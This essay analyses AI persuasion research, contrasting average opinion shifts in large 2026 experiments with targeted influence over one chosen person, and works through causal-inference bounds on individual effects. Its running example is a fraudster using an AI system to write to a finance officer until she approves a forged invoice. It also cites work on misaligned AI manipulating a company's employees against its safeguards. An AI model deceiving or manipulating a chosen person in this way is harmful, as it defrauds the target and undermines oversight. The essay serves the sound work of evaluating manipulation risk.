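# Average persuasion effects and influence over a particular person

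## Moving the average person and moving a chosen person

Most experiments on the persuasive power of AI systems measure the average effect on a group. In a typical design, a thousand survey participants talk with a chatbot about, say, a tax proposal, and then rate the proposal from 0 to 100. If their average rating is three points higher than that of similar people who never talked with the chatbot, the researchers report an effect of three points. A fraudster who wants a company to pay a forged invoice has a different task. A particular finance officer has to approve the payment, so he has an AI system write to her until she does. He only needs her approval, whatever her opinions are and however a thousand other people would have responded.

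How far the average person moves and how far a particular person can be moved are separate questions. The survey's three-point result is therefore neither proof that the officer is safe nor an early sign that she isn't.

1. How far do people move on average? The answer is the **average effect**.
2. How many people move a great deal? These people make up the **tail**, the small share of people (or of attempts) with effects far larger than the average.
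3. Can the system get this person to do this act? This is **targeted influence**: getting a person chosen in advance to adopt a particular belief or take a particular action.

A system can do well on any one of these and badly on the others. Suppose a chatbot adds exactly three points to everybody's rating. A campaign that wants to nudge a million voters would pay for that. But the tail is empty, and an officer who feels three points warmer towards a payment still has no reason to approve it. (One can imagine an officer so close to approving that three points tip her over. She would have to be most of the way there already.)

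Suppose instead that a chatbot has no effect on 995 people in a thousand and moves the other five by 60 points each. The average effect is 5 × 60 / 1000 = 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero in a survey of a thousand people. Yet the conversation may have been the most consequential of the year for those five. This system is also of little use to the fraudster unless he can identify the five beforehand, because a person he picks at random has a one in two hundred chance of being among them.

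A system may be good at only one narrow task, such as impersonating a supplier to get a payment approved. It finds the name of a real supplier, copies the style of the supplier's letters and the number of an open invoice, and writes to the officer who handles that account. The same letter would have no effect on a thousand survey participants, because none of them has a payment to approve and the letter contains no argument that would change anyone's opinion. The system would therefore show no persuasive power on any survey measure.

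### What an effect on one person is

Statisticians pin these quantities down by writing two possible results beside each person. Let Y(1) be what the person would think or do after exposure to the persuader, and Y(0) what the same person would think or do without it. The **individual effect** is the difference:

Y(1) − Y(0)

If a participant would rate the tax proposal at 58 after the conversation and at 50 without it, her individual effect is 8 points. The average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the mean of these differences over the population. Effect heterogeneity is how much the differences vary from person to person.

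Only one of the two results ever happens for each participant, so nobody can observe the effect on that participant. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. If a participant talked with the chatbot, her Y(1) can be recorded, but not her Y(0), the result she would have had without the conversation. Recruiting more participants does not help, since one result is missing for each of them too. Baishya and Srinivasan (2025), in *An Introduction to Causal Modelling*, call this a logical limit rather than an ordinary shortage of data.

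The average gets round the problem with a small piece of algebra. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Estimating the average effect doesn't require both results from the same person. Researchers can compare the mean of an exposed group with the mean of an unexposed comparison group, provided that people were randomly assigned so that the groups don't differ systematically in some other way. If the exposed group averages 55 and the comparison group 52, the estimated average effect is three points.

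Holland was plain about the price of this move. An average is just what a state education director needs when choosing one reading programme for every first grader in the state. Where effects vary widely and one particular unit is the one of interest, he wrote, the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it". (It still sets some limits on the individual effects that could be hiding beneath it, depending on the scale and on the rest of the data.)

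An effect is always relative to what happened to the comparison group. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), that group read information cards that leaned to one side, so Y(0) is a person's rating after reading slanted cards. A small difference would mean that the chatbot moved people little more than the cards did, though both could have moved them a good deal.

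One way to estimate an effect on a particular person is to test that person twice. Medical researchers routinely do this in crossover designs, where a patient takes one drug for a while and then another. According to *Individual causal effects from observational longitudinal studies with time-varying exposures* (2021), statisticians accept individual effects from such studies if they assume that the first treatment does not affect the second result and that the person's potential outcomes do not change over time. *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (Jiang and Ding, 2025) describes when such assumptions fail. Learning and adaptation can make an earlier treatment's effects linger even after a washout period, the gap that lets a drug clear the body, and fatigue or habituation can change a treatment's effect from one period to the next.

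Persuasion looks close to the worst case for both assumptions. A person cannot go back to never having heard the argument, and someone who has already had one odd request for payment reads the next one differently. Holland's example of something one can safely test twice is a light switch. Imbens and Rubin, in *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, go further and count the same person at a later time as a different unit. By their definition, the change in a participant's rating from before the conversation to after it is not an individual effect either. Her rating might have changed anyway, because she thought about the question for ten minutes or because she answered carelessly the first time.

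For the finance officer the outcome is a yes or a no, so there are few enough possibilities to list. Imbens and Rubin do this for an aspirin and a headache. With an approval in place of a cure, it looks like this:

| The officer | Y(1): the system writes to her | Y(0): it does not | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves only because of the message | approves | does not approve | +1 |
| Would approve anyway | approves | approves | 0 |
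| Will not approve in any case | does not approve | does not approve | 0 |
| Takes fright at the message and blocks a payment she would have let through | does not approve | approves | −1 |

If the system writes to her and she approves, she could belong in either of the top two rows, and we can't tell which from her behaviour. But if the request was a forged invoice, Y(0) is almost certainly 0, because nobody approves a payment to a nonexistent supplier unless somebody asks for it. A single success therefore shows an individual effect of +1. As with the light switch, this assumption about what would have happened otherwise can't be proved but is safe to make. In this respect, harmful acts are easier to study than opinions, because we can never be sure what opinion the person would have given anyway.

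It is hard to know beforehand whether a system can get a particular officer's approval, because the prediction has to rely on how other people behaved, and they may be quite unlike her. Her approving once shows that it was possible on that day, while a refusal shows that one message failed, and next week's message may be better.

### Persuasion, manipulation and social engineering

The letter to the officer and the chat about tax also work by different means. Akbulut and colleagues define **persuasion** as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and call it rational persuasion when it relies on facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject. **Manipulation** is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a special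 case of manipulation. In computer security, **social engineering** means deceiving or pressuring a person into an action that breaches security, such as opening a file or approving a change.

The forged invoice is social engineering, and it is also manipulation because it depends on a false belief. A blunt threat to the officer would be social engineering but not necessarily manipulation, since she may understand her situation perfectly. An honest argument that happens to move someone forty points is neither social engineering nor manipulation.

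*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) nests the terms differently. It treats persuasion, deception and incentivisation, meaning bribes and threats, as branches of manipulation. A plain bribe therefore counts as manipulation even though it leaves the target's reasoning intact. This suits the paper's purpose, which is to list every way an AI system might turn a company's employees against its safeguards, but it blurs the line between arguing with people and tricking them.

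Researchers decide how much trickery to allow in an experiment, and that choice affects how its results should be read. Akbulut and colleagues ran the model in two conditions. In one, they gave it a covert goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. In the other, they prompted it to use specific manipulative cues. Ratings from the first condition describe a model that was told not to deceive, a restriction no fraudster would impose.

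### Why a developer would cite a small average

Developers have begun to check how well models can influence people before releasing them. Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for identifying and containing severe risks from its models. The level is a threshold for models that somebody could misuse to change beliefs and behaviours systematically and substantially in high-stakes contexts. Akbulut and colleagues describe the methods behind the manipulation results that the company published with its Gemini 3 model.

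The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines harmful manipulation to include distorting behaviour or beliefs "by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The European Partnership for Democracy (2025), a network of organisations that support democracy, quotes this definition in its comments on election risks. An average effect is a sensible measure of influence over a large population, but it is much less clear what it measures for a decision-maker, who is in the finance officer's position with more at stake.

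A developer that wants to show its model is below such a threshold will probably make an **inability argument**, arguing that the model is safe in some respect because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) words the claim as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". It distinguishes this from arguing that safeguards would stop the model, or that the model would behave well even if it could do the damage. It describes inability as the simplest and best understood of the three arguments, and the one developers were largely relying on at the time, explicitly or implicitly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable) will rely mainly on inability, and that other arguments will replace it as capabilities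 grow.

The evidence for inability usually comes from a **proxy evaluation**, a test that stands in for the dangerous task and is easier to measure. Goemans and colleagues give the example of hacking, where puzzles known as capture-the-flag exercises stand in for attacks on real infrastructure. They call this a substitution, and they require the developer to give evidence that the test is representative of the real world.

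Some substitution is hard to avoid when studying influence over people. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that realistic tests of manipulation, unlike many other capability tests, need human participants. Akbulut and colleagues add that researchers cannot justify causing those participants real harm. So researchers use a survey panel, a scale from 0 to 100 and perhaps a small commitment of money.

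A small average from such a test is appealing because it comes from a randomised experiment, it has a margin of error, and the developer can compare it with last year's model. The reasoning behind it is also plausible. Shifting a stranger's view on a policy she has barely thought about ought to be easier than getting a trained employee to break a payment rule, so a model that cannot do the first will not manage the second. That may well be true of a given model.

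But it assumes that the survey is the easier task, which is only partly true. The participant is easier to persuade because the researchers pay her to read to the end, and no company rule makes her ask a colleague for a second signature. However, the persuader did not choose her, knows little about her, gets only one conversation and may be under instructions not to lie, all of which make the task harder. In the template of Goemans and colleagues, the claim that the survey is a fair substitute for persuading a chosen person would appear as a separate entry, with its own evidence, next to the test score.

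## What the large persuasion experiments measured

Two large studies from 2026 used such survey tests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how far AI models, champion debaters and professional canvassers moved people's opinions. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues (2026) counted how many people changed sides, hardened their view or committed money after talking with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model.

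### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paid them about £12 an hour. Three of the experiments dealt with opinions, and each participant in those three went through four steps.

1. She rated her agreement with one of ten positions on British policy by answering three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers took the average of her answers.
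2. The platform matched her at random with an AI model, a human persuader or, in the comparison group, a chatbot that talked with her about a neutral, non-political topic.
3. She and her partner exchanged text messages for up to ten turns. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Nobody told her whether the partner was a person or a machine.
4. She answered the same three questions again.

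The researchers reported each kind of persuader's average effect on these final ratings. They adjusted for each person's first rating, the issue and the number of conversations the person had already had, since many people took part more than once. Without this adjustment, the large differences in people's first ratings would obscure an effect of a few points. The neutral chat controls for any change caused just by typing for a quarter of an hour and answering the questions twice.

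In most groups of human persuaders, the most persuasive people won prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the better they did relative to the AI. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the researchers instructed them to persuade by providing information. The table gives effects in percentage points (pp), where one point is one step on the 0–100 scale.

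| Persuader | Preparation | Effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople (132) | none | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople (87) | came through a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters (56) | helped choose the issues and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Returning elite debaters (43) | a further 8 hours of coaching, including practice against the AI | 9.7 |
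| AI models, first two experiments combined | | 13.9 |

The researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader. The most persuasive, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 percentage points, four points below the AI average.

The AI's lead seems to come from volume. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater's averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly a debater's pace and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted the size of the effect, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that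 were false.

People's views move by roughly 13.9 percentage points when they are paid to read a great many claims about a question they have no personal stake in. The ability to persuade people this way may not help much with the finance officer, because she wants to know whether one invoice is genuine, and each extra claim in the message gives her one more thing to check.

### Donations, and what was left after some months

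The fourth experiment measured a behavior, donating to charity. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. On average, people who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the comparison group, and people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

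The AI's lead of 14.7 pence came from both more people giving and people giving more. The share of participants who gave anything was 6 pp higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Since nobody could give more than a pound, the extra givers account for at most 6 of the 14.7 pence, and the rest came from larger gifts. This matters when reading the result as evidence about individuals, because getting a refuser to say yes is different from getting a willing donor to give 80 pence instead of 60, and getting the finance officer's approval is more like the first.

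The researchers followed up with participants in September 2026. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people rated the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 pp immediately after the conversation to 1.9 pp (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they did with it.

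(The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, as they had the main experiments, though they checked that the difference between AI and humans survived corrections for people who didn't come back.)

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by participants merely giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. That seems right, and it makes the immediate effect more credible too. The decay is a problem for a campaign that needs opinions to hold until election day, but it doesn't protect the finance officer's employer, because a payment she approves will have left the account before the effect fades.

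### One set of conversations, two impressions

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that, among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it. Human persuaders converted between 24% and 34%, depending on the group. The AI's 48% conversion rate sounds more dramatic than its average shift of about 14 points, but both come from the same conversations.

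The two figures are compatible because a person counts as converted when their rating crosses 50, however far it moves. For example, ten people who oppose a policy might start with ratings of 5, 10, 20, 25, 30, 38, 40, 42, 45 and 48. If a chatbot adds exactly 14 points to each rating, the last five people end above 50, so the conversion rate is 50%, although nobody has moved more than 14 points. If a different chatbot adds 70 points to the two firmest opponents and nothing to anybody else, the average is again 14 points, but the conversion rate is 20%, and those two people have moved from 5 and 10 to 75 and 80.

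A conversion rate therefore depends heavily on how many people started near the middle, because a move from 49 to 51 counts as a conversion and a move from 5 to 45 doesn't. The pattern of change among the real participants presumably falls somewhere between those of the two invented chatbots, but neither 13.9 pp nor 48% is enough to determine where.

To get the AI's effect from the 48% figure, one must subtract the share of opponents who would have ended in support anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues' main text compares the 48% with the human persuaders' rates but not with the rate among people who had the neutral chat. The human rates can still help estimate the effect. The least successful group of human persuaders converted 24% of opponents. If those persuaders did not, on balance, put people off, the rate without any persuasion is 24% or lower, and the AI's net effect on conversions is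 between 24 and 48 percentage points. The comparison with human persuaders needs no such assumption because opponents were randomly assigned to the AI or a human. The AI converted 16.5 points more of the opponents than the humans did.

Hackenburg and colleagues also divided participants in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological traits, which produced 49 subgroups. The AI's lead over the human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of them. This does not show that the AI moved everyone about equally, because the lead is the difference between two effects. For example, if the AI moved younger people by 20 points and older people by 8, while human persuaders moved them by 14 and 2, the AI's lead would be 6 points in both groups, even though it moved the younger people two and a half times as far.

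The leads ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 pp. They varied most with participants' initial agreement. The lead was 8.7 pp among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 pp among people at the 75th, perhaps partly because those who already agreed had less room to move. It was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Each of the 49 figures is an average over hundreds or thousands of conversations, so it can hide as much variation as the overall figure does.

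### Google DeepMind's count of changed minds

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, one for each combination of three countries (the UK, the US and India) and three subjects (public policy, finance and health), with 10,101 participants in total. Participants gave a rating from 0 to 100 before and after either exchanging at least five rounds of messages with the model, which always argued for one side, or reading the slanted information cards.

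The rating measured something different in each subject. In public policy, it was support for a proposal. In finance, participants divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer drawbacks. Participants could then act. In public policy, they could donate part of a $3 bonus (or the local equivalent) to a civic group. In finance, they could stake a small extra bonus on the allocation they had just chosen. In health, they could give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

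The researchers measured belief change in two ways. If a participant started on the opposite side from the model, her belief counted as reversed if she crossed 50. If she started on the model's side, or at exactly 50, her belief counted as strengthened if she moved at least half of the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix.

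| Outcome | Subject | Read cards | Talked with AI told not to deceive | Talked with AI told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief reversed | Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| | Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| | Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Belief strengthened | Public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| | Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| | Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Money committed | Public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
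| | Finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| | Health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which make the effect look larger than the percentages do. In finance, 314 people reversed after talking with the AI that had instructions not to deceive, and 190 did not, so the odds of reversing were 314/190, or 1.65. Among card readers the odds were 153/282, or 0.54, which gives an odds ratio of 3.05. The share of people who reversed was less than twice as high with the AI as with the cards, so the odds ratio does not mean that three times as many people changed their minds.

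Of the 504 people who talked with the AI, 314 reversed their original view. At the card readers' rate, about 177 of the 504 would have reversed without the conversation, so it added about 137 reversals. The participants had formed their original view minutes earlier, from a few lines describing two fictional funds, so it was probably easy to change.

The AI had less effect on what people did with their money than on their beliefs. In public policy, the AI instructed not to deceive raised belief reversals by 14 pp over the cards but donations by less than 3 pp, a difference that could be due to chance. In finance, the money committed rose by 8 to 10 pp, which was unlikely to be due to chance. But participants there were backing their own final allocation, so the increase may partly reflect confidence after a long discussion rather than obedience to the model. Hackenburg and colleagues' donation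 result may differ because their model spent the whole conversation asking for the donation, whereas Gemini argued about the policy and the request for money came later, as part of the experiment.

In health, the model did no better than the cards on most measures, and sometimes did worse. Beliefs grew stronger among 50% of participants who talked with the AI told not to deceive, compared with 58% of card readers. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health topics made its conversations dull, and participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable. The researchers also note that the health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because they took the form of reviews by other users.

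The countries differed on every outcome in every subject. Nearly all comparisons between India and the UK or the US were significant, but fewer than half of those between the UK and the US were. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or commit money, even though fewer strengthened their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues reasonably conclude that findings from one country may not hold in another. But they pooled the AI groups with the card readers for these tests, so the results show that Indian participants behaved differently in the study as a whole, but not whether the AI added more in India than elsewhere. The policies and funds also varied between countries, so the materials may explain some of the difference.

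### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

Akbulut and colleagues used another AI model to search the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it was instructed not to deceive. But the two versions reversed beliefs at almost the same rate (49% and 46%) and drew donations from almost exactly the same share of people.

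Part of the explanation is that the cues do not all work in the same direction. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were associated with less change. Those in which it disparaged some group, or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the participant, were associated with more. Fear and guilt were among the most common cues, so a simple count combines cues linked to more change with cues linked to less.

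These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number they tested. The model may have put more pressure on stubborn participants, which would make pressure look ineffective. The count is also rough, because the AI judge did well on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of the difficult cases. Ordinary argument may also have produced most of the persuasion in both versions, which would fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about the number of claims.

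The instruction to manipulate made a difference in some areas, raising reversals from 41% to 55% in health and strengthened beliefs from 42% to 49% in finance. Akbulut and colleagues did not analyse the cues in those conversations, so the cues may or may not explain the increases. Participants in the health study also rated the manipulative version as more knowledgeable, and a livelier partner might have been more persuasive without any manipulation.

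### What the two designs have in common

Everyone in both studies had volunteered for paid tasks, and Hackenburg and colleagues also removed people who failed an attention check. The researchers acknowledge that people who would never agree to such a conversation may respond differently. An official or a finance officer could easily be one of them.

In both studies, the persuader and the participant were strangers, so the AI could not exploit the trust that a colleague or long-standing supplier starts with. Participants also had little say in the subject, apart from choosing a health concern in the Google DeepMind study. Hackenburg and colleagues let the debaters vote for the policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively, then used the same positions for everybody. This was fair to the human debaters, but the issues were probably easier than average to persuade people on.

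Participants had little at stake. Nobody in the donation experiment could lose more than a £1 bonus, and the largest bonus in the Google DeepMind study was $3 or £3. Participants in the DeepMind study also couldn't leave their browser window, because the researchers didn't want them to find out that the charities were invented. By contrast, a finance officer who doubts a supplier can look up the company or call it.

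### Whether the effects carry over to the world

Some of these features favour the persuader, and several writers argue that this makes the experiments a poor guide to influence outside them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that the effects are real, including the shift of about 10 points in a 2025 study of more than 42,000 British participants. But he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and thinks it is harder to get people's attention and then change views they already hold. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 using traditional methods, which is a useful saving for a campaign but not a revolutionary one.

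Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now buy a technology that beats champion debaters in experiments, and that experiments during real elections found effects several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. He argues that if this ability carried over to the world, its results should be visible, but he finds no evidence of them. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch 2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, similarly but more tentatively concludes that AI systems probably do not out-persuade professionals in the world, though it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive they are.

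The best evidence for the objection comes from a field experiment by Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, while the other two used an ordinary chatbot. One of those two groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 pp on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 pp. Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the risk to democracies, since chatbots can't force anybody to sit through an open attempt at persuasion.

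This is convincing as a claim about mass influence, and Hackenburg and colleagues concede much of it. They write that differences in how many people see a message tend to matter more than differences in how persuasive it is, and that a 14-minute conversation is hard to arrange outside a paid survey.

The best reply begins with Kalla's own figures, which show that the open conversation worked on people who had just spent eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot. The effect appeared as soon as the chatbot had people's attention, so the obstacle outside the laboratory is mostly getting that attention. This is the main difficulty for somebody who wants to move a million voters, but it may take very little effort for somebody who wants to move one person. The finance officer reads messages from suppliers because that is her job, and a user who confides in a chatbot every evening is already listening.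 A successful fraud against the officer would appear in a company's accounts rather than in an opinion poll, so it would not leave the kind of trace that Tadepalli is looking for.

This reply removes one reason for discounting the experiments, but it doesn't show that AI systems can persuade a chosen person. Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Akbulut and colleagues had their models pick a target or pursue one. Kalla's result is also evidence against one way of persuading a chosen person, which is to wear her down over weeks with arguments she doesn't recognise as persuasion. That evidence is weaker if the subject rarely came up. His chatbot argued only when a conversation turned to the policy, so a participant who never mentioned economics would have heard few arguments or none. The average effect of 1 percentage point could mean that the hidden arguments were weak, or that most people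 rarely encountered them. A persuader who could raise the subject himself would avoid the second problem but not the first.

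## What an average allows and rules out about individuals

Suppose a chatbot raises support for a tax proposal by an average of 3 points on the 0–100 scale. Every participant may have moved 3 points. Or 5% may have moved 60 points, from firm opposition to firm support or close to it, while the other 95% didn't move at all, since 5% of 60 is also 3. Kim, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*, point out that one average fits many distributions of individual effects, and that each calls for a different policy response.

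The average does rule some distributions out, provided that nobody moved backwards, meaning that no participant ended up lower than she would have been without the conversation. Suppose a share p of the participants moved by at least 60 points. They alone add at least p × 60 to the average, and nobody's backward movement cancels any of it. The average is 3, so p can't be more than 3/60, or 5%. In general:

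share of people moved by at least t ≤ average effect / t

If the average shift is 3 points and nobody moves in the opposite direction, at most 30% of people can have moved by 10 points or more, and at most 10% by 30 points or more. These limits come from Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability. The case where 5% move 60 points and nobody else moves also reaches the limit, because at most 5% can move that far.

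This limit is the most useful feature of a small average for a developer making an inability argument. But it restricts how many people moved, not which ones, so the finance officer could still be one of the 5%. It also applies only to people like the participants and to the message they received.

That limit no longer holds if some people move the other way. Suppose half of the participants move 60 points towards the chatbot's position and 45% move 60 points away from it. The average is still 30 − 27 = 3 points, but ten times as many people have moved 60 points towards the chatbot's position. The scale still sets a limit, because nobody can fall by more than 100 points. With the same average, at most about 64% of participants could rise by 60 points, while the other 36% fell from 100 to 0.

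Nobody should believe in that chatbot, but a mild version of it isn't absurd, since people do sometimes turn against a position because of how somebody argued for it. If backward movement takes at most 1 point off the average, then the people who moved forwards added at most 4 points, and the limit becomes 4/60, or 6.7%. So a little backward movement loosens the limit only a little. (The same sum deals with sampling error. If the confidence interval around the 3 points runs up to 4, the cautious limit is again 6.7%.)

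### When the outcome is a yes or a no

For a yes-or-no outcome, we can calculate exactly how much the averages leave open. Suppose 10% of people donate to a charity without talking to an AI system and 15% donate after talking to it. What share of people donate only because of the conversation?

The four kinds of people are the same as in the finance officer's table. Let a be the share who act only because of the exposure, b the share who act either way, c the share who never act, and d the share who would have acted but are put off. The experiment gives two equations:

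a + b = 15% (everybody who acts after exposure)

b + d = 10% (everybody who acts without it)

Subtracting one from the other gives a = 5% + d. Since d can't be negative, a is at least 5%. The people who are put off all belong to the 10% who would have acted anyway, so d is at most 10% and a is at most 15%.

| Share of people who… | If nobody is put off | If as many as possible are put off |
|---|---|---|
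| act only because of the exposure (a) | 5% | 15% |
| act either way (b) | 10% | 0% |
| never act (c) | 85% | 75% |
| act only without the exposure (d) | 0% | 10% |

Both columns produce the same experimental results, however many people take part. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general form. Writing P1 for the share who act with exposure and P0 for the share who act without it:

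max(0, P1 − P0) ≤ a ≤ min(P1, 1 − P0)

They also prove that the experiment alone can't support a narrower range. If nobody is put off, the range is just the plain difference, which is 5% here.

The same reasoning sets a minimum for the chance that a particular person who acted after exposure did so because of it. If 15% of exposed people act, and at least 5% of exposed people act only because of the exposure, that chance is at least a third. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required an exposure to more than double the risk before assigning legal responsibility for a harm. Doubling the risk makes this chance at least a half, so the courts' rule is a cautious version of "more probable than not".

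Economists prefer to measure persuasion only among people who would not otherwise act. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the persuasion rate as the share of these people who would act if exposed to the message. In the donation example, 90% of people would not otherwise donate, so the rate is 5/90, or 5.6%, if the message puts nobody off, and could be as high as 15/90, or 16.7%, if it puts some people off. Jun and Lee assume that it puts nobody off. In their main example, anyone who would vote Republican without watching Fox News, a conservative American channel, would also do so after watching it. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) treats this assumption as plausible because persuasive messages push in one direction, and shows that without it researchers can give only a range for the rate.

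The assumption that a treatment moves nobody backwards is less safe for conversations than for vaccines. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014) illustrates it with the flu vaccine, which nobody has found to make flu more likely. In Google DeepMind's health studies, beliefs strengthened among 58% of the people who read cards and 50% of those who talked with the model told not to deceive. Unless that gap is due to chance, at least 8% of participants would have strengthened their belief after reading the cards but not after talking with the model, so the conversation would move them backwards relative to the cards.

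Without the assumption that the model put nobody off, the share of people it won over can fall anywhere in a very wide range. In the finance studies, 52% of card readers and 60% of people who talked with the same model committed money. The share who committed money only because they talked with the model rather than reading the cards is somewhere between 8% and 48%. At 48%, the model won over everybody who would otherwise have kept their money and put off most of the people who would otherwise have committed it. General knowledge about people makes that hard to believe, but the counts are consistent with it.

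Weak exposure also widens the range of possible persuasion rates. If a researcher gives people free newspaper subscriptions and almost nobody reads the newspaper, Jun and Lee show that the upper limit on the persuasion rate approaches 100%, even when nobody is persuaded in the opposite direction. Kalla's eight-week experiment may have this problem to a small degree, if the policy rarely came up in conversation.

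Sometimes even the top of the range is informative. Researchers had found that televised presidential debates sway fewer voters than people commonly believe. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, reanalysed those findings without assuming that viewers and non-viewers are comparable, and even the upper limits on the debates' persuasive effect stayed modest.

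### Counting the people a change harms

Anyone who runs a service has reason to care about the people in the bottom row of the table. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022), a researcher at Netflix and Cornell, asks how many people a change makes worse off. Suppose half of a website's users click a button on the old page and half click it on the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have turned every clicker into a non-clicker and vice versa, or anything in between. Kallus therefore argues that an average effect of zero doesn't show that a change is harmless.

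Kallus narrows the range by dividing participants into groups based on what is known about them beforehand, working out the range within each group, and averaging the results. In the donation example, suppose that 10% of the participants give to the charity every month and would do so with or without the conversation, and that nobody else gives unprompted. Everybody else who donates then does so because of the conversation, so the share who donate only because of it is exactly 5%. Kallus proves that the range narrows to a single figure only if, in every group, the outcome is certain either with the treatment or without it. He tried the method on a career counselling programme for unemployed people in France.

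Harmful acts often meet this condition. For a forged invoice P0 is zero, so both ends of the range equal P1. If 2% of the officers in a test approve a forged invoice, then 2% approved it because of the message. For such an act the average effect simply is the share of people moved, and no hidden backward movement can disguise it. (It is still an open question whether the tested officers resemble the one the fraudster has in mind, and how many of them would have to refuse before the refusals meant much.)

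### Bounds for ratings on a scale

In an experiment with ratings, researchers can see how the ratings are distributed in each group as well as the two averages. Suppose that 50% of people would rate the proposal at 40 or below without the conversation, and only 30% would rate it at 60 or below after it. Even if that 30% all came from the first 50%, the other 20% must have gone from 40 or below to above 60. So the conversation raised the ratings of at least 20% of people by more than 20 points each.

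The upper limit comes from counting people who can't have moved more than 20 points. Anyone who would be at 40 or above without the conversation and at 60 or below with it has moved by at most 20 points. The tightest limits come from repeating both counts for every pair of points 20 apart and keeping the best result of each.

To write this down, let F0(y) be the share of people at or below the rating y without exposure, F1(y) the share at or below y with exposure, and G0(y) the share strictly below y without exposure. Then, with max standing for the largest value over all ratings y (or zero, if that is larger):

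max [F0(y − δ) − F1(y)] ≤ share moved by more than δ ≤ 1 − max [F1(y) − G0(y − δ)]

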